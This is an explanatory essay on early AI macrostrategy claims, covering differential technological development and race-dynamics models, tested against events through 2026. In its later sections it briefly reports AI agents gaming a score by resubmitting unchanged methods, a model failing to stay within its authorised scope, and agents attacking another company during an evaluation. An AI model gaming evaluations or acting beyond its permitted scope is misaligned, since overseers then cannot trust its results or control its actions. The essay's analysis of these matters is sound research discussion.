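# Early claims about AI strategy that held up through the deep learning era

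## What early AI macrostrategy was, and how to test whether a claim held up

Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions may affect humanity's long-term prospects. Researchers in the field ask which dangers could end civilisation or permanently spoil its future, which technologies matter most, and what people can usefully do about them decades in advance. Artificial intelligence (AI) became their largest subject. Between about 2000 and the end of 2018, a small group of philosophers, computer scientists and independent writers, many of them at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), drew conclusions about how advanced AI would affect the world and how people should prepare for it. At the start of that period nobody knew how to build such AI, and most AI researchers thought it was far off.

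People who look back on this early macrostrategy often credit it with six conclusions that lasted:

- Societies should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that protection arrives first (differential technological development).
- Competing developers will feel pressure to give up safety for speed (race dynamics).
- When any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, a harmful act happens too often, because the most optimistic agent decides (the unilateralist's curse).
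- AI developers need strong information security, since anyone who steals a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, can run the model.
- Computing power, or compute, is a chokepoint: so few companies supply the chips that whoever controls the supply controls much of what follows.
- States will come to play a central role in AI.

If these conclusions survived a complete change in how people build AI, that is some evidence that strategic thinking can reach correct conclusions before the technology exists. But whether they survived has to be checked claim by claim, which is harder than it looks.

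### Who did the work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, founded the oldest of the organisations, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000 to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human machines. He soon began to worry that such machines might be dangerous, and by 2005 the institute had turned to managing that risk. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

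The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with three years of funding from the author James Martin. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), written by one of its researchers, is the fullest account of the institute. In its first years FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director, and they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became central to its work around 2011, when FHI held its first conference on the subject and hired the first of two technical AI safety researchers. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined to start a programme on AI governance, meaning how institutions should manage AI even if engineers can make it safe. The programme grew into FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, but a faculty freeze in 2020 stopped it from hiring or raising funds,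 and it closed on 16 April 2024.

Most of these people did not call their work macrostrategy when they began it. Sandberg writes that the word emerged only in FHI's later years, and Bostrom (2016) used it as the title of a talk, *Macrostrategy*. The field still has no single agreed name, according to *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A shared method united the work. FHI's researchers looked for "crucial considerations", arguments or facts that would radically change which course of action looks best. Sandberg compares finding one to realising that you have been holding the map upside down.

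That method is why a conclusion about AI might still hold after the kind of AI changes. An argument about how rivals behave when the prize is large does not depend on what sort of program they are racing to build. This abstraction is also a weakness, because a sufficiently general claim is very hard to disprove.

### What they thought was coming

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, described a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human, rewrites its own source code, becomes better at rewriting it, and repeats the process until it surpasses its makers. He expected that writing the seed would take humans "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding", and he rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. His model of success was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb. He wanted the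 project finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

Two years later, Yudkowsky (2002) set out the theory in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He described a mind as a system of many specialised, interdependent parts, arranged in five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He blamed AI's past failures on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle behind intelligence, and counted the enthusiasm for neural networks as an example. Early promoters had boasted that these networks used the brain's parallel architecture, but he thought they could have claimed a likeness to an earthworm's brain at most. He accepted that people could train neural networks on any problem easy enough for the available computing power. Yudkowsky (2001) had also treated safety as a matter of design in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which set out the goal architecture that programmers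 would need to build into a benevolent machine.

FHI gave a good deal of attention to whole brain emulation, a different route that involves scanning a nervous system and copying its functional structure into software. This would produce a mind without anyone needing a theory of intelligence. FHI held a workshop on emulation in 2007 and published a technical roadmap the next year.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), the best-known work of early macrostrategy, grew out of the AI chapter of a book on existential risk that he started in 2009. Bostrom argues that machines can come to exceed human intelligence by several plausible routes, and he does not commit to one. Once a machine gets near that point, it will probably improve quickly, in an "intelligence explosion". The first superintelligence may therefore gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large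 that it can impose its will on everyone else. Nothing guarantees that its goals will be good, because high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis). It is extremely hard to control such a system or to give it human values, which humans do not agree on anyway. Bostrom concludes that the default outcome is probably catastrophe, and that developers should collaborate, put safety first and be willing to slow down.

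From about 2012 the most capable AI systems were large neural networks, which differ from both the seed AI and the emulated brain. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does well on many examples. Nobody writes the resulting skills by hand. From about 2019 networks trained to predict text proved able to do many tasks that no one had designed them for. OpenAI released the best-known product of this kind, ChatGPT, in November 2022. From about 2024 developers turned such models into agents, which carry out long chains of actions with software tools.

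Yudkowsky's early judgement about how to build AI was close to backwards. Roughly, what worked was a few general principles and a great deal of hardware. Whether trained systems will improve themselves in the way he imagined is a separate question. He later wrote on his website that he considered everything he had produced in 2002 or before "completely obsolete".

### Dating a claim, and asking whether it could have failed

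Someone can be wrong about how engineers will build a machine but right about how governments will react to it, so strategic claims should be tested separately from technical ones. The first step is to find when a claim was first published, and the second is to see which of the three technical shifts came later: deep learning from about 2012, language models from about 2019, and agents from about 2024.

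This step alone shrinks the record a little. Bostrom introduced differential technological development in a 2002 paper, so it predates all three shifts. His paper on information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information such as an accurate recipe for a dangerous virus, dates from 2011. But the journal articles on race dynamics and the unilateralist's curse appeared in 2016, though drafts circulated from about 2013. Bostrom's paper on openness in AI development came out in 2017. The report on malicious uses of AI, the first research agenda for AI governance and Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI capabilities all came out in 2018.

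Those later works date from the deep learning era, so they can't have "survived" it. Their authors were also close to the field. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then newly founded, gave a talk at FHI's conference in January 2011. The arrival of language models and agents has tested the claims of 2013 to 2018, which is still a substantial test, but a smaller one than the word "early" suggests. *Superintelligence* is hard to place because an early manuscript circulated at that same conference, but the book came out three years later. This kind of test has to use the published text, because readers can check it and can't check what someone remembers from a draft.

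The next test is whether the claim could have failed, since many statements about the future cannot. Yudkowsky chose 2010 as the probable deadline for beating destructive nanotechnology, and warned that nobody could count on having until 2020. The year 2020 passed without a nanotechnological war, but that doesn't make the warning a miss, because he had also written that slower progress was "equally possible". A warning about what people can't count on is compatible with nearly any outcome, so this one may have been sensible, but it deserves no credit as a prediction and little blame.

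Categories have the same problem. *Superintelligence* distinguishes "oracles", which answer questions, from "genies", which carry out commands. According to *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On*, a sceptical 2024 essay in Quillette, ChatGPT is an oracle and the custom versions that OpenAI released a year later are genies, so OpenAI has passed key milestones that Bostrom defined. This gives Bostrom too much credit, because a classification of possible machines does not become a forecast when somebody builds one of them. He would deserve credit for saying which kind would come first, when it would come, or what would follow from it.

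A claim that passes both steps is then compared with events up to late 2026. A vague claim can seem to hold up because it loosely resembles what happened. "AI companies will compete" matches almost any week's news, while "competition will lead a company to drop a safety measure it would otherwise have kept" requires specific evidence, which might contradict it. Claims about governments have a further complication, because people who predict that officials will take an interest in AI and then brief those officials may help make the prediction come true. Bostrom addressed a United Nations meeting in October 2015, and Sandberg lists eight FHI researchers who received invitations to present to the British parliament.

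### Mechanism, forecast and advice

Most of the famous claims combine three claims under one name: a mechanism that explains why one thing leads to another under certain conditions, a forecast that those conditions will come about, and advice about what to do. Events can support one of these and count against another.

*Superintelligence* contains a mechanism, forecasts and advice. The orthogonality thesis is part of the mechanism. It concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't depend on when anything happens. The intelligence explosion and the decisive strategic advantage are forecasts, and they would fail if AI improved steadily over many years while several companies and countries stayed level with one another. The call to collaborate and be willing to slow down is advice, and its merit doesn't depend only on the forecasts. Slowing down might be wise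 even if progress were gradual, for reasons that have little to do with a single machine taking over. It might also be useless in the world Bostrom described, if nobody could get rivals to agree.

The distinction matters most where the mechanism is mathematical, as with the race model and the unilateralist's curse. If the derivation is correct, the result follows from the assumptions and later events can't refute it, so it means very little to say that the result "held up" through the deep learning era. Events can only show whether real AI developers resemble the agents in the model closely enough for the result to apply, and whether the remedy works when people try it.

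Advice is the hardest of the three to score. Advice that nobody followed has no outcome to check, and judging advice that somebody did follow still requires guessing what would have happened without it.

### Counting the failures

If all six claims pass, how impressive that is depends on how many claims were made in total. If a group of researchers made eight strategic claims in twenty years and six of them lasted, they had remarkable judgement. If they made sixty, and each had a one in ten chance of looking right later by luck, we would expect six successes from luck alone. A list of the lasting claims compiled afterwards would look the same in both cases.

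Nobody has published the full count, which would be large for FHI. The institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007 alone, most of a decade before its best-known work on AI. Much of that was not about AI, and many papers make no claim that events could test. Even so, an admirer looking for successful claims has far more than six to choose from.

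The retrospectives do not supply the missing half. Sandberg acknowledges that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, and that on many topics FHI was not the only early actor. He devotes some thirty pages to what the researchers found out. In a section headed "Where we failed", he writes that FHI neglected university politics, communicated badly with the rest of Oxford, and did not reorganise itself properly as it grew. These are all failures in running an institute. The section mentions no research conclusion that turned out to be wrong, though there must have been some in nineteen years of work on a highly uncertain subject.

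In its guide, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that macrostrategists often cannot check their conclusions against reality. It then cites the field's "track record of influence" as a reason to join, with examples that include the moral status of AI systems and the welfare of wild animals. For more successes, it refers readers to those that FHI highlighted in retrospect. Influence is relevant to [what the research was worth], but an idea can reach an AI company's agenda without being true.

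A smaller gap in the record can't be closed. Researchers who take information hazards seriously sometimes decide not to publish what they think, so an unknown number of their conclusions, good and bad, have no publication date. The published failures, such as the 2010 claims about seed AI, are easy to find, and the six successes mean little until they are compared with those failures.

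## Differential technological development: getting protective technology first

Some technologies are dangerous and others protect against them, so it would be better to get the protective ones first. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) named this idea differential technological development. The paper spends a few paragraphs on it near the end of a long survey of ways humanity could die out or ruin its future, and cites Eric Drexler and Bill Joy, who had written about the same dangers earlier.

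### Why order might matter more than prevention

Bostrom started from the premise that it is "probably impossible" for governments to stop people from developing a technology that is feasible and could make a lot of money. The world has many independent powers and little surveillance, so some people will violate any ban. An imperfect ban can still be good enough if a few violations don't undo the benefit, as with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But Bostrom was worried about microscopic robots that could copy themselves in the wild, and a single violation of a ban on those might end humanity.

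People have some influence over how fast different technologies develop, and so perhaps over the order in which they arrive. Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology this means funding vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology it means putting defences in place before many independent powers can attack. He considered work that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country does it and gains an advantage over its enemies.

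His doubts about bans applied mainly to technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. The most capable AI models need huge numbers of advanced chips, which come from a few very large factories, so the argument that nobody can enforce a ban is weaker for them than for tiny robots.

Bostrom returned to the principle in *Superintelligence*, where he assumed more generally that people will eventually develop most feasible technologies as long as research continues. His later wording singles out technologies that raise or lower existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Even a technology that is certain to arrive can do much less harm if protective technology arrives first. According to *Differential technological development*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom considers and rejects the argument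 that a policymaker who cuts funding for a field because of where it might lead achieves nothing, since somebody else will do the research anyway.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous technology carries a 2% chance of catastrophe each year until a protective technology arrives and removes the danger completely. If the protection arrives ten years after the danger, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that time is 0.98^10, or about 0.82, so the gap carries a risk of about 18%. In general, a yearly risk of *p* over a gap of *g* years gives a total risk of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*g*.

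| What changes | Gap (years) | Yearly danger | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 2% | 18% |
| Protection arrives 6 years sooner | 4 | 2% | 8% |
| The dangerous technology arrives 6 years later | 4 | 2% | 8% |
| Both arrive 6 years later | 10 | 2% | 18% |
| All progress runs twice as fast | 5 | 2% | 10% |
| All progress runs twice as fast and the yearly danger doubles | 5 | 4% | 18% |
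| One project brings protection forward by 3 years and the danger by 4 | 11 | 2% | 20% |

The total risk here depends only on how long the dangerous technology exists before the protective one and how dangerous each year of that gap is, so slowing both technologies equally delays the risk without reducing it. Getting the protection a year sooner helps as much as getting the dangerous technology a year later. This is useful if bans can be evaded, because a government can fund vaccines without anyone else's agreement.

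The example also shows how the principle can go wrong. In the last row, a project succeeds in bringing protection forward by three years but leaves the world worse off because it also speeds up the dangerous technology. Real protection is also rarely complete. Bostrom describes a modified mousepox virus, accidentally created by Australian researchers, that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. If protection only cuts the yearly danger from 2% to 1%, the remaining danger still adds up to about one chance in three over forty years.

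### Later versions

Nick Beckstead applied the principle to philanthropy in GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015), which explained the thinking of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that wanted both to fund science and to reduce global catastrophic risks. Those aims can conflict, since faster progress in some field might make a catastrophe more likely. Open Philanthropy thought it had very little ability to predict such effects, and it presumed that technological progress is good unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. This is much weaker than Bostrom's version. Under it, a funder has reason to check certain fields before speeding them up, but no one has to plan the order in which technologies arrive.

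In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) tried to make the principle usable by governments. They noted that people who work on responsible innovation usually try to improve one technology at a time, and proposed looking at how technologies affect each other's risks. They divide risk-reducing technologies into three kinds: safety technologies, which make the dangerous technology itself safer (such as carbon capture for coal power); defensive technologies, which limit the harm it does (such as sea walls); and substitutes, which provide the same benefit with less risk (such as solar panels). They could point to energy policy as a precedent, since governments already promote low-emission energy over fossil fuels. They also argue that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely.

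Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the idea a political slant in 2023 under the name "d/acc". The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He favours technologies that let individuals and small groups defend themselves without relying on a central authority. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, credits him with combining ideas that people often think conflict. Buterin's approach conflicts with part of Bostrom's 2002 list, which recommends surveillance as a protective technology because it makes rules easier to enforce. A supporter of decentralised defence would probably consider most surveillance dangerous.

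### Telling protection from danger

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has taken this problem further than anyone else mentioned here. His *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) goes through Bostrom's paragraphs line by line, then lists five technologies that informed people classify in opposite ways. A missile shield protects a country from attack, but may also make it more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. The ability to strike back after a nuclear attack threatens another country with destruction, but also deters that country from attacking. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or let companies and governments influence people's minds. Some people see geoengineering as a defence against climate change, while Bostrom's 2019 paper warns against forms that would let one person alter the climate.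 Even vaccines can help an attacker who has protected his own side, though Nielsen thinks they are protective on balance.

The most awkward example is Bostrom's own. In 2002 he named superintelligence as a technology especially worth promoting. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could speed up progress in nanotechnology and so shorten the period between dangerous replicators and adequate defences. This is the row in the table where all progress runs twice as fast. Nielsen objects that a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, which would make the situation worse, as in the row where the yearly danger also doubles. By 2014 Bostrom still held the principle but had changed his view of what it implied for AI, and he was asking AI developers to be willing to slow down.

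Nielsen suspects that how people sort technologies into protective and dangerous depends partly on which danger they are hearing about. Nanotechnology was the prominent fear in 2002, so AI looked like a remedy, and now AI is the prominent fear. That seems to me to explain the change in general opinion, though Bostrom also had another twelve years to think about AI.

He thinks some cases are easy. Fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft plainly reduce risk, but these are existing technologies with known effects, and the principle is meant to guide decisions about technologies that nobody has built yet.

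### Safety research that makes AI more capable

AI safety researchers face a version of this problem in their daily work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the method, worked on it from 2017 to 2020 as part of alignment research, which aims to get AI to do what people intend. The method also made chatbots far more useful and less likely to insult users, which helped attract customers and investors.

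Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, a view he had already set out in 2023. Christiano had answered similar criticism shortly before then, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). Christiano stands by his work on RLHF but doesn't think progress in RLHF automatically counts as progress in alignment.

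In the discussion of Christiano's post, a critic argued that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Christiano replied that other people would have developed RLHF or something similar, and that the public would soon have noticed what language models could do anyway. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Both guesses cover only how much ChatGPT sped up advanced AI. Applying the principle also requires knowing how much sooner RLHF produced usable safety methods, which is even harder to guess.

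*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models' scores on AI safety benchmarks, or standard tests, with the same models' general knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores rose closely with general capability and with the compute used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as an improvement in safety, which is the practice the title refers to. The paper proposes counting work as safety research only if its goals are measurably separate from general progress in capability.

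The models in that comparison are now old, and a correlation does not show that safety research causes capability. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes of every kind, including harmful ones. That is a real benefit, but it would have come without any safety funding. A funder who sees the score on such a benchmark rise therefore can't tell whether the funding contributed.

### Giving defenders a head start

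Some AI models are useful to both attackers and defenders. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, helps the people who repair them and the people who break in through them. The developer can't release the protective use separately, but can choose who gets access first. If defenders have the model some months before everyone else, they can repair important software before attackers have an equally good tool. This fits Bostrom's 2002 wording, which was about when dangerous capabilities become available to many independent powers, rather than when somebody first invents them.

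A head start helps only if defenders find the flaws, write the repairs and get people to install them before attackers obtain a comparable model, whether from a rival developer, by theft or from published weights. Early access also requires the developer to judge which people count as defenders, rather than which technologies are protective.

### Using AI to speed up the protection

If AI systems can do safety research, protective technology might arrive sooner without anyone having to slow dangerous technology. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asks whether AI models, which now help to build their successors, can give alignment researchers the same help. Anthropic makes the Claude models, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

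*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported an experiment on ten known failures. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into helping with something harmful. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received its scores and tried again. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and another instance of Opus 4.8 checked their code for this.

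A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

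On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents because their result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

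Another test in the same study is closer to what the principle requires, because a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

These results are impressive, but differential development needs safety to improve faster than capability, which the experiment did not test. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model noticeably worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions, but not methods that made it better. That is a sensible rule for a company that wants safe and useful products. Agents that can raise a safety score by trial and error can presumably raise a capability score the same way. The researchers themselves worry that alignment may improve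 more slowly, because feedback on capability is easier to get and the more serious failures may only appear in tasks that last for days.

People may also believe the protection has arrived when it hasn't. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated researchers could make systematic errors on these tasks that neither humans nor other agents notice, even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work. Developers would then release a dangerous system because they were confident it was safe. Chen and colleagues chose failures with good public benchmarks partly to avoid this problem, and they accept that their results may not extend to research without such benchmarks.

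### How well the claim has held up

The mechanism is sound but almost true by definition, so we need to test whether the arrival dates of protective and dangerous technologies move separately. They do for many vaccines and for clean energy. In AI, the same research often moves both dates, and it is hard to tell by how much, as the dispute over RLHF shows.

Bostrom's forecast that people would develop a lucrative technology despite its dangers has come true for AI so far. This was a fairly easy test, since no major government tried to ban advanced AI and nobody knows how well a ban would have worked. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. Locks are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition also seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive. The forecast that an early superintelligence would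 reduce other risks remains untested.

The principle works best as advice where people already agree on what counts as protection. In AI, it is useful to ask whether a research project is protective, but the principle rarely provides the answer. Nielsen recommends that independent people from different backgrounds reassess each line of work regularly, and that historians study which technologies had surprising effects. A funder who takes the principle seriously would have to do something like this for every large grant, and would still rely on estimates as uncertain as those for ChatGPT, on which two well-informed people differed by a factor of at least two.

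## Race dynamics: why competitors cut safety

A company that spends an extra six months making an AI model safer may lose customers, investors and staff to a rival that doesn't. If every company reasons this way, they can all end up taking risks that each would have avoided without competitors. This pressure also threatens differential technological development, which depends on developers being willing to wait for protective technology before building what it protects against.

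### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), FHI's version of the argument, uses game theory to model *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*. Each team also picks a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

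A team that abandons all precautions gains one point, so *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If *µ* is 10, most teams are too far apart for one point to change the winner, but if it is 0.1, almost any team can win by being careless enough.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

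In the model's first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. *Racing to the Precipice* describes this as a fairly good fit for AI in 2013, because groups knew their staff and budgets but had little idea how hard the problem was. All the teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*.

Now let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, because its own AI would bring it *s* on average and a rival's would bring it *s*(1 − *e*). The expected gain is therefore *ε* × *se*/*µ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has just made a disaster more likely by *ε*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, and the team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

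*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If *µ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), which grows with the number of teams (*n*) and with how much they mind losing (*e*).

### What happens when teams know more

Suppose instead that each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has less to gain from cutting corners and more to lose from a disaster. Weak teams take bigger risks but rarely win. In equilibrium, each team chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

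If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's lead over the second team, *Δ*, matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. It would expect about *s* − *Δ* from winning, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* from letting the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level of safety, again up to 1, and takes almost no precautions if its lead is tiny.

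Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the total risk of disaster:

| What teams know | Risk of disaster | When *µ* is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nµ/((n+1)(en−e+1)), if µ < en−e+1 | (en−e+1)^n / ((n+1)µ^n) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)), if µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)) + (µ−e)^(n+1) / (e(n+1)µ^n) |

With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, for example, two teams that know only their own capability choose *s* = *x*/2. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is one in three. The same formulas give the other figures here, all for *µ* = 2:

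| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Nobody knows the value of *µ* for real AI, so these numbers are not forecasts, but they show how strongly the result depends on things people might change. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They also suggest encouraging teams to merge and directing research towards kinds of AI for which carelessness brings little advantage.

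More knowledge makes a race more dangerous, just as more rivals and more hostility do, though fewer people would have guessed it. Teams are safest when they know nothing, and in the table they are usually least safe when they know everything, because some leaders discover that a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues present this as an example of what Bostrom calls an information hazard.

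The 2013 model already had exceptions. When skill matters less and the rivals are less hostile (*µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5), two teams face a 56% risk with private information and 42% with public information. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and capabilities are private. With *µ* = 10 and *e* = 1, going from two teams to five lowers it from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to cut safety.

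### How later models changed the result

The 2013 model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxed both assumptions for a race between two states. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began as FHI's governance team, published an earlier version of the paper.

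In this model, luck affects who wins. If one state's score is higher by *d*, it wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when *m* is 10, and almost always when *m* is 100. The 2013 model corresponds to an infinite *m*.

If neither state knows its capability, safety is now *µ*/(2*eP*), again up to a maximum of 1. *P* is the probability that a state's capability, after adding a random term for luck, lies between 0 and *µ*. Without luck, *P* is 1 and the formula becomes the earlier *µ*/(*en*) for two teams. With more luck, *P* is smaller and the states choose more safety, because cutting corners is as dangerous as before but less likely to win the race.

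When capabilities are public, states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close together may race to the bottom. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that small leads matter a great deal. In other races public information is safer than private information, so the 2013 result that public information can increase danger applies to far fewer cases than it first seemed to. Their results still support the basic claims that more hostility reduces safety and that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

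The danger is greater when the loser of the race can also cause a disaster. Each state then bears only part of the responsibility for safety, so it has an incentive to leave the work to its rival, much as countries leave cutting carbon emissions to others. A lagging state becomes more careful because its choices matter even if it loses, but not by enough to compensate. This version looks more like AI in 2026, when several companies run powerful models at once and any of them could have a serious accident.

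A large lead does not always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models when states will deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state holds back from unsafe deployment unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise Stafford's work as finding that a wider gap between bitter rivals raises the risk, whereas in the 2013 model a wider gap between the top two teams always lowers it.

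In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues write that leading AI companies publish their capabilities and still invest heavily in safety, contrary to the 2013 predictions. This criticism is fair for companies with nearly equal capabilities, because the public-information formula then predicts almost no safety. But the 2013 model doesn't generally predict that competitors abandon safety. In the example above, when two teams have private information, the winner still chooses two thirds of complete safety on average. A company can also invest heavily in safety while investing much less than it would without competitors.

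Much therefore depends on how decisive the real race is. Several American companies have stayed within months of each other for years, so it has not been very decisive so far. If AI systems begin to build their own successors, a lead of a few months might grow quickly and become permanent. The race would then be much closer to the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

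Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is close to a clear case of a company dropping a safety measure because of competition. The policy sets out which safeguards the company's models need. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The new version dropped this pledge, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

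This is almost a restatement of the model's public-information formula, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so a team has room to be careful when it is well ahead but not when it is level with its rivals. Anthropic's founders worried about AI's dangers and wanted to show that a careful company could succeed, so it was probably the developer most likely to keep an unconditional pledge.

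The change need not have been selfish. If one careful company pauses while less careful companies carry on, the pause may achieve little and may put them ahead. But a team in the model can reason the same way, since it also prefers its own safe AI to a rival's. Unconditional promises are easier to make when nobody expects to have to keep them, and the case doesn't show whether Anthropic would have kept this one if a pause had become difficult for other reasons, such as a shortage of money.

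### The pauses of autumn 2026

The two leading American developers both stopped voluntarily, which developers who cared only about winning would never do. OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". Later in September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

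OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful at the time. In July its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. It was also short of computing power. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT tier so it could serve existing ones. A pause in training may be a smaller sacrifice when customers are competing for the same chips. Still, the simplest picture of a race does not explain why the company gave up a finished model it could have sold.

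OpenAI stayed in the race. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that by late November the company had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google had released Gemini Neon.

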